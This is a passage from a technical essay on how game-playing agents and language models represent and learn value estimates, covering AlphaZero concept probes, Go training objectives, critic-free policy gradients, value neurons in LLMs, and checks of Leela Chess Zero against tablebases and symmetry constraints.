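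Tesauro's cancellation removes errors common to the positions that follow the two moves being compared, whereas averaging removes errors that vary between positions. Neither helps if the network overrates every position that follows one move but not those that follow another. For instance, a network that misjudges a certain type of blocked position could overrate a move that leads to many positions of that type.

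### Chess concepts inside the network

AlphaZero starts with the rules and random weights. McGrath and colleagues investigated whether it develops something like human chess concepts. They mainly used probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict a concept from the activity in one layer of the network. If a probe predicts the concept well in positions it was not fitted to, that layer contains information about the concept in an easily readable form. They tested for concepts from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation function and 116 of their own, such as forks and pins. They fitted probes to 20 layers at many points during a million training steps, using positions from human games.

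They also fitted formulas that predict the value head's output from the concepts themselves. The results give a rough timetable.

| Training steps | What McGrath and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material begins to predict the network's value estimate |
| 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to matter; probes for many concepts start to improve |
| 64,000 | From the tenth layer on, a probe explains over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score |
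| 128,000 | The weights of the pieces are close to the conventional ones |

Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik looked at games between different stages of the same program before seeing these figures. He thought the 16,000-step version evaluated material only crudely, and that the 64,000-step version improved on the 32,000-step one mainly in how it handled king safety. His judgment is subjective, but it matches the order in the table.

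The formula for the piece weights w was v ≈ tanh(w·d + b), where d lists one side's surplus of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and tanh keeps the prediction v between −1 and +1. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues had derived piece values from AlphaZero in a similar way in 2020, while studying chess under altered rules. Training on the results of self-play brought AlphaZero's weights close to the conventional values, which human players arrived at over centuries and which Shannon's formula also uses.

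Several concepts involving pawns were hard or impossible for the probes to read, and most of the successful probes were imperfect. McGrath and colleagues examined the 12 most extreme cases in which the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all of them White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish can leave such captures out of its evaluation function because its search follows them to the end, as Shannon recommended. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

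### Whether material is a goal or a predictor

AlphaZero's value estimate rises with material, as any accurate forecast of results would, because in most positions the side with more pieces wins more often. The fitted piece weights would therefore look the same whether the program uses material only to predict results or values it for its own sake. Distinguishing the two requires evidence from positions where having more material does not help to win.

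Kramnik noticed that the version of the program trained for 64,000 steps made long-term sacrifices of material against the 32,000-step version, which underestimated them. He also saw the 128,000-step version accept some of these sacrifices and defend successfully. This growing skill in judging when a sacrifice works is what one would expect if the program uses material to predict wins and keeps learning when that prediction fails. However, a program that sought both material and wins could also make sacrifices if it gave wins more weight.

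Researchers can also intervene in the network. McGrath and colleagues warned that probes reveal only correlations, since a concept that a probe can read may just accompany something else the network uses. They suggested changing the activity from which the probe reads the concept and observing the effect, but noted that this might put the network in a state that never occurs in play. If v fell when researchers suppressed the signal for material, that would show that the network uses material in its evaluation. The same would happen in a network that only predicts results, so the test would still not identify a goal.

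AlphaZero's design makes it unlikely to show the stronger sign of a goal described earlier, which is taking material after the search has found that doing so loses. The program chooses moves from the search's visit counts, so material can influence its choice only through v or p. If v gives material too much weight, the program loses games, and training on those results should reduce that weight. The policy head could keep favoring captures, especially in unfamiliar positions, but a move's prior probability matters less as the search visits that move more often.

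Later work on the policy head has mostly used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines a version with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, following earlier evidence that the network considers future moves without any external search. It uses activation patching, which copies internal activity from a run on one position into a run on another to find out which parts of the network affect the chosen move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors override this look-ahead. A network may therefore compute a relevant continuation and still choose a different move, which resembles the habit described above. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced the network's main components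 with sparser ones that are easier to interpret, and used them together with interventions to trace its tactical reasoning.

These studies go beyond correlation, but they mainly explain how the network chooses a move and do not test whether material is a goal. There is less comparable work on Go. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* notes that a 2023 study of Leela Zero, an open-source copy of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, measured only how predictions diverge between layers.

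Networks can also contain chess knowledge without having learned to evaluate positions from results. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Adam Karvonen found in 2024 that a language model trained only on written sequences of moves forms a representation of the board and uses it in its computations. Learned chess knowledge may not transfer well, however. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) discusses a network trained on Stockfish's evaluations that is rated 2750 in ordinary chess but drops to near amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The usual piece values are still a reasonable guide in Chess960, so the network's strength in ordinary chess must have depended on much more than counting material.

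### Winning and winning by a large margin

A game of Go ends with a score, but AlphaGo and its successors learned only from who won.

| Move | Chance of winning | Margin if it wins | Margin if it loses | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 98% | 1 point | 1 point | +0.96 |
| Ambitious | 80% | 20 points | 10 points | +14 |

A program trained on results should choose the safe move where one trained on the score would choose the ambitious one. When several moves are nearly certain to win, a program trained on results has no reason to prefer the one that wins by more, so it may give away points that a human player would keep. This is consistent with the objective, since the designers asked only for wins. But Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) point out in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* that such slack moves occasionally lose a winning position. In those cases the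 program's estimate was wrong, because the moves were not equally safe.

In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) tested training directly on the score instead of on wins and losses. They modified Leela Zero to predict the final margin on a 9 × 9 board and trained it on 1.4 million games of self-play. It played competently, but was much weaker than SAI, a related program that learned from wins and losses. The difference was about 1,500 Elo points, which corresponds to the weaker program winning roughly one game in 5,600. The program also lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, despite having a clear advantage in several. In balanced positions, it sometimes played to increase its margin when a narrow win was available, and lost as a result. It also seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a larger gain.

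The reward would be expected to produce this overreaching. The large difference in strength is harder to interpret, because training stopped making progress early and a larger network did not help. Pasqualini and colleagues mention a common argument that training on scores is unstable because a single point can change the winner. The experiment was one training run on a small board, so it does not separate the effects of unstable training from those of pursuing a different objective.

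KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, mainly maximises its chance of winning but also includes a smaller term for the score. Pasqualini and colleagues describe the total as a weighted sum of the win rate and the expected value of a nonlinear function of the margin. According to Schmidt and colleagues, this function was tuned by hand and works well in practice. A cap on the score term can limit its influence. Suppose a win counts +1 and a loss −1, and the margin can add or subtract at most 0.1. The safe move in the table is then worth at least 0.96 − 0.1 = 0.86 and the ambitious one at most 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the program still chooses the safe move. Among moves that are equally certain to win, it now chooses the one with the larger margin.

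SAI learns to estimate margins from wins and losses alone. It predicts how the chance of winning would change if one side received bonus points. If giving the opponent ten points would make the game even, the program is about ten points ahead. SAI can also aim for a larger victory by giving the losing side an imaginary bonus, so that the leader must gain more points to stay ahead.

Schmidt and colleagues avoided choosing a value for each margin by giving their version of AlphaZero only an ordering of outcomes, such as a quick win above a slow win and a slow win above a draw. The reward is the fraction of recent training games with a worse outcome for the same side. If a win in 11 moves is better than 70% of recent outcomes, its reward is 0.7. These rewards change as play improves, so the network predicts outcomes instead of rewards. It estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and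 the number of moves remaining. The program converts these estimates into a value using the latest rewards.

They tested this on a small game in which two chess kings try to pass each other on a 3 × 9 board. Agents trained only on the result took a long time to stop making moves that kept a theoretical win but delayed it until the game timed out. Samuel's program had the same trouble when every move led to another stored win. Even after training, these agents did not resist as long as possible in lost positions. The agent trained on the ordering learned slowly at first, because it needed a record of past games, but then quickly learned to play well by this standard.

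The method still turns the ordering into numbers, because Monte Carlo tree search has to average them, and those numbers determine how much risk the agent will take. If one side won 95% of its recent games and lost 5%, its slowest win is worth only about 0.05, while its fastest is worth nearly 1. An even gamble between the fastest win and a loss is worth about 0.5, so the agent should prefer it to a certain slow win. Schmidt and colleagues offer an optional bonus that widens the gap between losing and winning, but the designer has to choose its size.

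## Agents trained without a value estimate

AlphaZero and the programs modelled on it need numerical values because their search averages them. Other strong agents have neither a value network nor a hand-written evaluation function, so we can use them to test whether an agent in a large game must estimate the value of intermediate positions. Some compute such estimates during play. Others choose moves directly, and it is harder to establish whether their policies still contain an estimate.

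### Programs that scored positions only by rollouts

Programmers found it much harder to write an evaluation function for Go than for chess, partly because the safety of a group of stones can depend on the whole board. In 1993 Bernd Brügmann tried using random games instead. In the simplest version, the program plays thousands of random games to the end after each legal move, then chooses the move with the best average result. In 2006 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone combined random games with a growing search tree, a method now known as Monte Carlo tree search. Two years later MoGo, a program of the same type running on 800 processor cores, beat the professional Kim MyungWan with a handicap of nine stones.

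These programs do score unfinished positions. A procedure that returns the average result of 1,000 rollouts from a position is an evaluation function, even though nobody wrote the scores and the program did not learn them. The program computes each score afresh from the rules and a way of choosing moves. Rollout-only play therefore shows that an agent can play without learning or storing an evaluation function, though it still uses scores.

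The scores are policy values for the players in the rollouts. In the small game tree at the start, if Black replies at random, Black errs half the time after every move, so A and B both score 0.5 and C scores 0. A losing move scores 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9 if only one of Black's 20 replies refutes it and the others lose. Programmers made such misleading scores less of a problem by making the rollouts less random, for example with patterns for sensible local replies. This improved the scores without programmers specifying which positions were good.

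### Training a policy on results alone

A policy network turns a position directly into move probabilities. REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, can train one without any value estimate. The agent plays a game with result R, and the training process then adjusts every weight θ:

change in θ = α × R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the move the agent made in position sₜ, and ∇ log π measures how much a small change in θ affects the log-probability of that move. A win makes every move the agent played more likely, a loss makes them all less likely, and a draw changes nothing. Bad moves in won games also gain probability, but bad moves occur more often in lost games, so the errors average out.

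Suppose White chooses only between A and B, and a single weight θ sets the probability of A to 1/(1 + e⁻ᶿ). When that probability is 0.5, ∇ log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. A wins 40% of the time, B wins 10%, and all other games are draws. Leaving out α, the average change is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.075. Training therefore makes A more likely without ever recording that A is worth 0.4 and B 0.1.

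DeepMind used this method in AlphaGo, described in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). One of AlphaGo's policy networks first learned to imitate human moves and then improved through REINFORCE on the results of self-play. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the version that only imitated people. Playing without search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The first round of training used no value estimate, and adding one in a second round helped only slightly. This is strong evidence that training on wins and losses can improve a Go policy without a value network, though this policy had already learned from human moves.

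Evolution strategies use even less information. The training process makes many copies of a network with small random changes to the weights, lets each copy play, and shifts the weights toward the changes that scored best. It needs no record of the moves each copy made. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2017 that this method did better than an established actor-critic method on 23 Atari games and worse on 28.

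Language models now provide many examples of training without a critic. The question is the starting position, each token (a word or part of a word) is a move, and an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, and the training process compares each result with the group's average. A common form of the comparison is:

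advantage of answer i = (Rᵢ − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the training process never scores a half-finished answer. The group's average estimates the policy's value only at the question, before any of the answer is written.

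*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on two models, using 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and other areas. The table gives average scores on 17 benchmarks. PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, trains a separate network, the critic, to score every partial answer. RLOO and DAPO have no critic. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect.

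| Training | What it subtracts from the result | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | The result of one other answer | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | The average of eight answers | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| PPO | The critic's estimate | 57.2 | 49.3 |

The methods without a critic achieved about 90% of PPO's improvement. Both models could already solve many of the problems, and OLMo's score on one coding benchmark rose from 15% to about 88%, so some of the gain may have come from learning to present answers in the expected form. The comparison still shows that training on final results can improve a long sequence of choices without scoring the steps in between.

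### Why an inaccurate critic can still help

The quantity that these methods subtract from the result is called a baseline, written b. It replaces R in the REINFORCE update with R − b. This does not change the average update, because the average of ∇ log π over all possible moves is zero:

Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so changing a weight cannot change their sum. This makes the average of ∇ log π, weighted by those probabilities, zero. Multiplying by b keeps the average at zero, provided b does not depend on the move the agent chose. In the example with A and B, the two values of ∇ log π are +0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero when the moves are equally likely.

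A baseline does change how noisy the updates are, so a rough value estimate can make training more efficient, while a very bad one makes it slower. In the same example, the average of (R − b)² is 0.25 with no baseline, 0.19 when b is the policy value of 0.25, and 3.25 when b is 2. The benefit is greater when most games end the same way. If White won 90% of games and drew the rest, a baseline of 0.9 would reduce the average from 0.9 to 0.09.

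Andrew Ilyas, Logan Engstrom and colleagues reported this pattern in simulated robot-control tasks in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2020). The critics fitted their training targets well but poorly approximated the true policy value, which the researchers estimated from many more rollouts. Using the critics as baselines still made the updates less noisy than using no baseline, although the true value would have helped much more. An agent can thus learn a good policy with help from a critic whose estimates are inaccurate.

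This tolerance for error applies only when the critic serves just as a baseline, as it did in the PPO runs by Choi and colleagues. If training bootstraps from the critic, the critic's errors can change which moves the policy learns.

Using more rollouts per question makes the baseline more accurate, but each update then covers fewer questions. An update with 512 answers can cover 64 questions with eight answers each, or 256 with two each. Choi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed baseline, the noise in the update grows with the number of answers per question, because answers to the same question provide less varied information. This may explain why RLOO, whose baseline is the result of a single answer, performed about as well as DAPO.

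### Best moves that are simpler than their values

Training without a critic leaves open whether a good policy has to contain the values in some other form. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, construct a one-player game in which it does not. The game uses a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with inputs of 0 or 1. In outline, it works as follows:

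1. The agent sees the whole circuit, but the value of every gate starts as unknown.
2. On each turn, the agent picks a gate. If the game already shows the values of that gate's inputs, it fills in the gate's value.
3. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the final gate has the value 1.

For example, let gates 1 and 2 be inputs with the values 1 and 0. Gate 3 computes the AND of gates 1 and 2, which gives 0, and gate 4 computes the NOT of gate 3, which gives 1. The agent wins by picking the gates in numerical order. This rule is best for every circuit in which each gate's inputs have lower numbers than the gate itself. An agent that follows it reaches the final gate, and if that gate has the value 0, no other moves could have won. The agent can therefore play perfectly without knowing whether it will win.

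The value of the starting position, by contrast, is the output of the circuit. Computing that output is P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that parallel computing cannot speed up such problems very much, and a neural network with a fixed number of layers computes mostly in parallel. Under a standard assumption of this kind, Feng and Zhong prove that such a network, with size polynomial in the size of the circuit, can represent the best policy but not the values.

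The game's formal definition gives the reward on every turn after the final gate shows 1, which would favour finishing early. The argument is simpler if the game gives the reward only at the end, as a board game does. Playing the game out with the policy also computes the value, one gate at a time. A rollout in Go works the same way. The policy and the rules determine the value, but the network does not need to compute it to choose a move.

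The circuit game is unusual because the agent never has to judge its chances. Feng and Zhong describe another game in which the agent first chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and trying to earn 1 by solving a hard puzzle. To choose well, the agent needs to know whether the puzzle has a solution, so the best policy is as hard to compute as the value. Chess players face similar choices, such as whether to force a draw or keep trying to win. A strong chess policy therefore seems unlikely to avoid judgments about value as completely as the circuit policy does.

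The opposite gap, where the best moves are hard to compute but their values are easy, can't be large. An agent with exact values for all its moves can find the best one by comparing them. Feng and Zhong use this to show that the best policy is never much harder to compute than those values when the number of moves is moderate.

They also looked for the gap in four simulated robot-control tasks. They trained agents, then fitted new neural networks to the agents' policies and to the corresponding values. The error was larger for the values in every case. However, the policies were outputs of neural networks, which may have made them easy for another network to copy.

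*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) is sometimes relevant to this comparison, but its example has a complex policy as well as complex values. The state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Both actions shift all the digits one place to the left, and the second also adds 2⁻ᴴ, where H is roughly how many steps ahead rewards matter. The reward is approximately the first digit, so the agent should create as many future 1s as possible. The best policy is to check digit H + 1 and use the second action if that digit is 0.

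This rule is short, but as a function of the state it switches between actions so often that it has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces, or 32 when H is 4. The value function is a fractal. Dong and colleagues prove that even a policy earning 92% of the best possible reward needs exponentially many pieces. The way actions change the state is simple in their example, so the example supports learning the rules of an environment and planning with them, but it does not show that a policy can be simple when the values are complex.

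### What capable agents must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do prove that sufficiently capable agents must contain something, namely a model of how their environment responds to actions. They consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the probability that a certain action leads from one state to another, the agent's policy determines an estimate of P with an error of at most:

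√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a perfect agent and P = 0.5, the bound is 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.01 when n is 5,001.

In the proof, the estimate comes from giving the agent a choice between two goals. One goal might be to make an action succeed at most k times in 100 attempts, and the other to make it succeed more often than that. If the agent's choice changes at around k = 30, the probability of success is about 0.3. The researcher learns this from the agent's choices without looking inside the network.

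The theorem's setting has no reward function, but the agent must favour the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its policy must reflect how some chances of success rank. A researcher who has extracted the transition probabilities could also calculate the chance of reaching a goal from any state, but the theorem does not show that the agent does this calculation or stores the result. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals one step ahead, nothing useful about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

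The theorem does not cover an ordinary chess program either. It applies to agents that are competent at many goals, while the program only tries to win. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false in chess because captured pieces do not return. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to environments the agent can only partly observe, but its conclusion is still about world models.

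### Values implied by move probabilities

For one kind of policy, the move probabilities themselves reveal values. Suppose the agent maximizes its average reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The usual bonus is τ times the policy's entropy, −Σ π log π, which is largest when all moves are equally likely. Let Q(a) be the value of making move a, including any later bonuses. In a single position, the agent chooses its probabilities to maximize:

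Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − τ Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

The probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one move to another brings no gain, which requires Q(a) − τ log π(a) to be the same for every move. Calling this common quantity V(s) gives:

τ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

Suppose move A is worth 0.4, move B is worth 0.1 and τ is 0.3. The best policy then plays A with probability 0.73 and B with probability 0.27. Someone who knows τ and these probabilities can calculate the difference in value, 0.3 × log(0.73/0.27) = 0.3. But values of 0.9 and 0.6 would produce the same probabilities, so the probabilities show how much better one move is than the other but not whether the position is good.

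A complete game can supply the missing constant if there is only one decision-maker, no chance, and no reward before the end. The value of a move then equals the value of the position it leads to. Applying the identity at each remaining step gives:

V(s) = R − τ × the sum of log π for the remaining moves

Suppose a player has one move left, with τ = 0.5, and can choose a result of 1 or 0. The best policy chooses them with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12. Both results give the same V, since 1 − 0.5 × log 0.88 and 0 − 0.5 × log 0.12 are both about 1.06. V is greater than 1 because it includes the entropy bonus, whereas the average result under this policy is 0.88.

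These formulas require a known τ and a policy that is exactly optimal for a reward with this bonus. REINFORCE without the bonus does not produce such a policy. In the example with A and B, it keeps pushing the probability of A toward 1, so the ratio of the two probabilities depends on how long training has lasted. The second formula also does not apply to a two-player game without changes, because the opponent moves between the agent's turns.

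A related formula applies to a language model whose training penalizes it for departing from an earlier version of itself. Under ideal conditions, the change in a token's log-probability then gives its value relative to the other tokens. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Three models each wrote four possible continuations at every paragraph, and the formula selected one. Their average accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. On an easier set of problems, the formula did better than random, 92.8% to 90.7%. It therefore contains some information there, but it is not a dependable way to read values from real models.

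### Value information inside language models

Value information could also exist in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers each layer passes to the next. Xu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from one layer's hidden state whether the model would answer a question correctly. In their main tests, they used the state from before the model began its answer. They measured the small network's performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a question the model later got right than to one the model got wrong, so guessing gives 0.5.

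In tests on four models, the probe's AUC was between 0.69 and 0.73 on MATH500 and between 0.59 and 0.66 on ARC, a set of science questions. The overall average was 0.67. Question length alone gave an AUC of 0.62, and for one model it predicted success better than the probe did on both sets. The probe also had a small advantage because the researchers reported its results at the best setting for how many inputs to keep. The model's hidden states therefore contain a modest amount of information about its chances of success before it starts to answer, though some of that information may come from simple signs of difficulty.

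The signal was stronger after the answer. In tests on another set of mathematics problems, the AUC was mostly above 0.8. The probe lost little accuracy when it ignored more than 99% of the hidden state's coordinates. Xu and colleagues call the remaining coordinates "value neurons".

The researchers also looked for information about intermediate steps. They measured how much a paragraph helped by having the model complete the solution many times from just before it and from just after it, then comparing the success rates. They trained a second probe to predict this change, using only paragraphs that changed the success rate by more than 0.3. When they used the probe to choose among four continuations at each paragraph, average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 67.3% for the best alternative, which was to ask the model how likely each candidate was to be right. A model without a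 value network can therefore still contain useful information about unfinished solutions.

Much of this information seems to come from the earlier training on text rather than from training on results. Xu and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B before reinforcement learning with two models that different teams had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. In each model, they selected the 1% of coordinates most important to a probe. The original model shared about 44% of these with each trained model, whereas random selections would share about 1%.

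Choi and colleagues used such information to build a critic. Their method, POISE, uses a linear formula to predict the model's success rate on a question from its hidden states and its uncertainty about its tokens. For Qwen3-4B on one mathematics dataset, the predictions correlated at 0.87 with the success rate over eight answers, compared with 0.68 for a separate critic as large as the model. The formula had the higher correlation in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

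The comparison favours the formula in one respect, because the formula uses a finished answer while the separate critic is given only the question. The hidden states for the question alone were much less informative than those from the model's reasoning. Using a finished answer also complicates training, because a baseline must not depend on the answer it helps to judge. POISE has the model write two answers to each question and uses each one to calculate the baseline for the other. When Choi and colleagues removed this step in a test on mathematics, the trained model's score fell from 50.1 to 40.7.

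With the step in place, POISE averaged 58.1 on the 17 benchmarks for Qwen3-4B and 49.9 for OLMo-3-7B, slightly above PPO for both models. The hidden states therefore contained enough information to replace a large critic. However, the training procedure used this information, and the experiment does not show that the model also uses it when choosing its next token.

### Testing whether the model uses the information

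Probes of language models, like those of AlphaZero, show only correlations. Xu and colleagues therefore zeroed the 1% of coordinates most important to their value probe, one layer at a time, in a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained on correct answers. The intact model solved 75.2% of MATH500 problems.

| Layer | Value coordinates removed | Random coordinates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
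| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

The model clearly uses these coordinates. Xu and colleagues repeated the test in layer 2 on other tasks to find out whether the damage was specific to reasoning. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 52.8%, while accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four percentage points.

The result does not establish that the model uses these coordinates as an estimate of its chances. They could carry other information that the model's reasoning depends on, and the near-total failure after the change to layer 5 looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of an estimate. The difference between tasks could also be due to the length of the answers. A factual answer may need only a few tokens, while a mathematical solution can need hundreds, so small faults have more opportunity to accumulate.

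Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They note that the probe might select different coordinates if given different sample answers, and that some of the selected coordinates may just have unusually large values. Removing several kinds of coordinates already known to be unusually large or important did less damage than removing the selected ones, but this does not rule out every such explanation.

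A more direct test would raise or lower the value signal partway through a solution while changing as little else as possible. If the model used the signal as an estimate, a lower value might make it abandon its approach or check its work, and a higher one might make it continue. Xu and colleagues leave such experiments to future work.

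## Learned estimates checked against known answers

An agent can use a wrong value estimate. To check an estimate, researchers need positions with known values, and large games have few of these. They have therefore used games small enough to solve, chess endings covered by tablebases, and Nim, where a short formula gives the winner. When no exact value is available, they can still compare the agent's estimates for positions that must have the same value, such as mirror images.

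These known answers are all game values, whereas AlphaZero-style training fits the network to the policy value. A network's estimate can therefore differ from a tablebase and still be accurate for the value it was trained to predict.

### Every position of tic-tac-toe

Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero-style agents on tic-tac-toe, 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe, and Connect Four. Ordinary tic-tac-toe has so few positions that they could compare the value head's estimate for every legal position with its exact value. After 500,000 games of self-play, with 25 search simulations per move, the agent played optimally against a perfect opponent.

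Its value head was less reliable. The researchers measured the squared difference between the estimate and the exact value. Estimates lie between −1 and +1, so this error cannot exceed 1 in a drawn position. An error above 1 therefore means the estimate favours the wrong player, and an error above 3.5 means the network rates a won position below −0.87 or a lost one above +0.87. Errors clustered in both ranges, and about 4% of all positions had an error above 3.

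The largest errors were in positions that the agent had rarely or never visited in training. The loss function weights each position by how often it occurs in the training games, so rare positions have little influence on what the network learns, and its estimates for positions that never occur are extrapolations. Grupen and colleagues also trained an agent whose games began from random positions, so that it visited every position many times. This agent made almost no large errors, which shows that the network could represent the correct values.

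The ordinary agent could play perfectly because good play avoids most of these positions. The policy head was also right in many positions where the value head was wrong. In one position that the value head rated as lost, the policy head picked the winning move. If the agent makes that move and wins, the position's value under the agent's own policy is +1, so the gap between that value and the value head's rating is estimation error and isn't explained by players making mistakes.

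### When the policy and the values disagree

AlphaZero's loss function trains the policy head and the value head separately and does not penalize contradictions between them. To measure these contradictions, Grupen and colleagues turned the value estimates into a second policy:

πᵥ(a | s) = exp(v(sₐ)) / Σ_b exp(v(s_b))

Here sₐ is the position after move a, and v is its estimated value for the player who made the move. They compared this policy with the agent's usual one, πₚ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

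D = Σₐ πₚ(a | s) log(πₚ(a | s) / πᵥ(a | s))

Suppose one of three moves wins, the other two lose, and πₚ always plays the winning move. If the value head correctly gives +1, −1 and −1, πᵥ plays the winning move with probability 0.79, and D is 0.24. If the value head swaps the values of the winning move and one losing move, the probability falls to 0.11 and D rises to 2.24.

D is above zero in this example even when both heads are right, because estimates between −1 and +1 cannot make πᵥ give one move all of the probability. With one winning move among nine, correct values give a D of 0.73. D therefore depends partly on the number of moves and on how strongly the policy favours one move. This may help explain why the agent trained from random positions had the most accurate values but showed more disagreement than the ordinary agent. Grupen and colleagues concluded that accurate values can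 still be inconsistent with the policy.

Their remedy changes training in two ways. The agent sometimes chooses its move from πᵥ instead of from the search, which brings the two policies closer. Training also creates variants of each position by rotating and reflecting it and swapping the players' pieces, then adds to the training data the variant whose estimate differs most from the original's. Together, these changes halved the disagreement in tic-tac-toe and made errors above 3 less common, at 0.6% of positions.

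The larger games have too many positions to check individually. Grupen and colleagues made agents play their least likely moves for 100,000 games and collected endgame positions with errors above 1. On the 4 × 4 board, they found more than 10,000 positions that three separately trained agents all misjudged. Errors shared by several training runs are systematic, since errors caused by the random initial weights would tend to differ between runs. The table gives averages over the collected positions.

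| Game | Error, ordinary agent | Error, modified agent | D, ordinary agent | D, modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe | 2.63 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.327 |
| Connect Four | 2.36 | 1.29 | 0.975 | 0.425 |

The researchers selected these positions because the first agents had large errors on them, so the figures do not describe typical positions. The selection also favours the modified agent to some extent, since even another ordinary agent might do better on them than the first agents did. The modified agent still judged these positions badly. For comparison, all of them are wins or losses, so a network that always answered "draw" would have an average error of 1.

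### Chess endgames

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela Chess Zero's moves with tablebases for endgames of three and four pieces, counting the kings. They used positions in which a wrong move would change the result, and counted a mistake when Leela turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They tested a weak network from early in training and a strong one, each with and without search. Adding up their counts over 20.7 million positions gives these error rates:

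| Network | Policy head alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.003% |

For the strong network, search reduced the number of mistakes from 47,586 to 714, and none of these were in three-piece endgames.

In some endgames, the remaining errors are more frequent in positions whose result is unusual for that endgame. A queen usually beats a rook, and only 3.4% of the tested positions with those pieces were draws. Without search, the strong network went wrong in about 2% of those draws, compared with 0.25% of all positions in that endgame. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) found a similar difference with a later version of Leela, which made mistakes in 4.6% of the draws and 0.8% of the wins. When a queen and rook faced a single pawn, another endgame with few draws, it made mistakes in 3.4% of the draws and 1.1%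 of the wins. In endgames where draws were more common, neither draws nor wins were consistently harder. One would expect this pattern if the network relies on how an endgame usually turns out and misses the exceptions.

Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by the distance to mate (for draws, the distance to the mate that would follow a mistake). The network without search made mistakes more often in groups with fewer positions. This resembles the effect of rare visits in tic-tac-toe, but it is weaker evidence because they counted positions in the tablebase, and Leela's training games may contain a very different mixture. They left a count of the training positions to future work.

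These error rates are for moves, so they do not measure the value head's accuracy, but a few of the worked examples include its values. In one position, two king moves win and a third only draws. The value head gave 0.91 after the drawing move, and 0.85 and 0.39 after the winning ones. Leela's search ranked the drawing move first until it had run about 12,000 simulations.

The estimate of 0.91 for a drawn position may not be an error. If defenders in the training games nearly always made losing mistakes there, the policy value could be about 0.91. The tablebase can't be used to check this. Haque and colleagues could have checked it with rollouts under the training settings, but they did not run any.

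### Positions that must score alike

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looked for errors in Leela's scores without using known values. Leela scores positions from −1 to +1. If two positions must have the same value but their scores differ by 0.5, at least one score is wrong by at least 0.25. The table shows how often the scores differed by more than each of three thresholds.

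| Positions compared | Number tested | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections of a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
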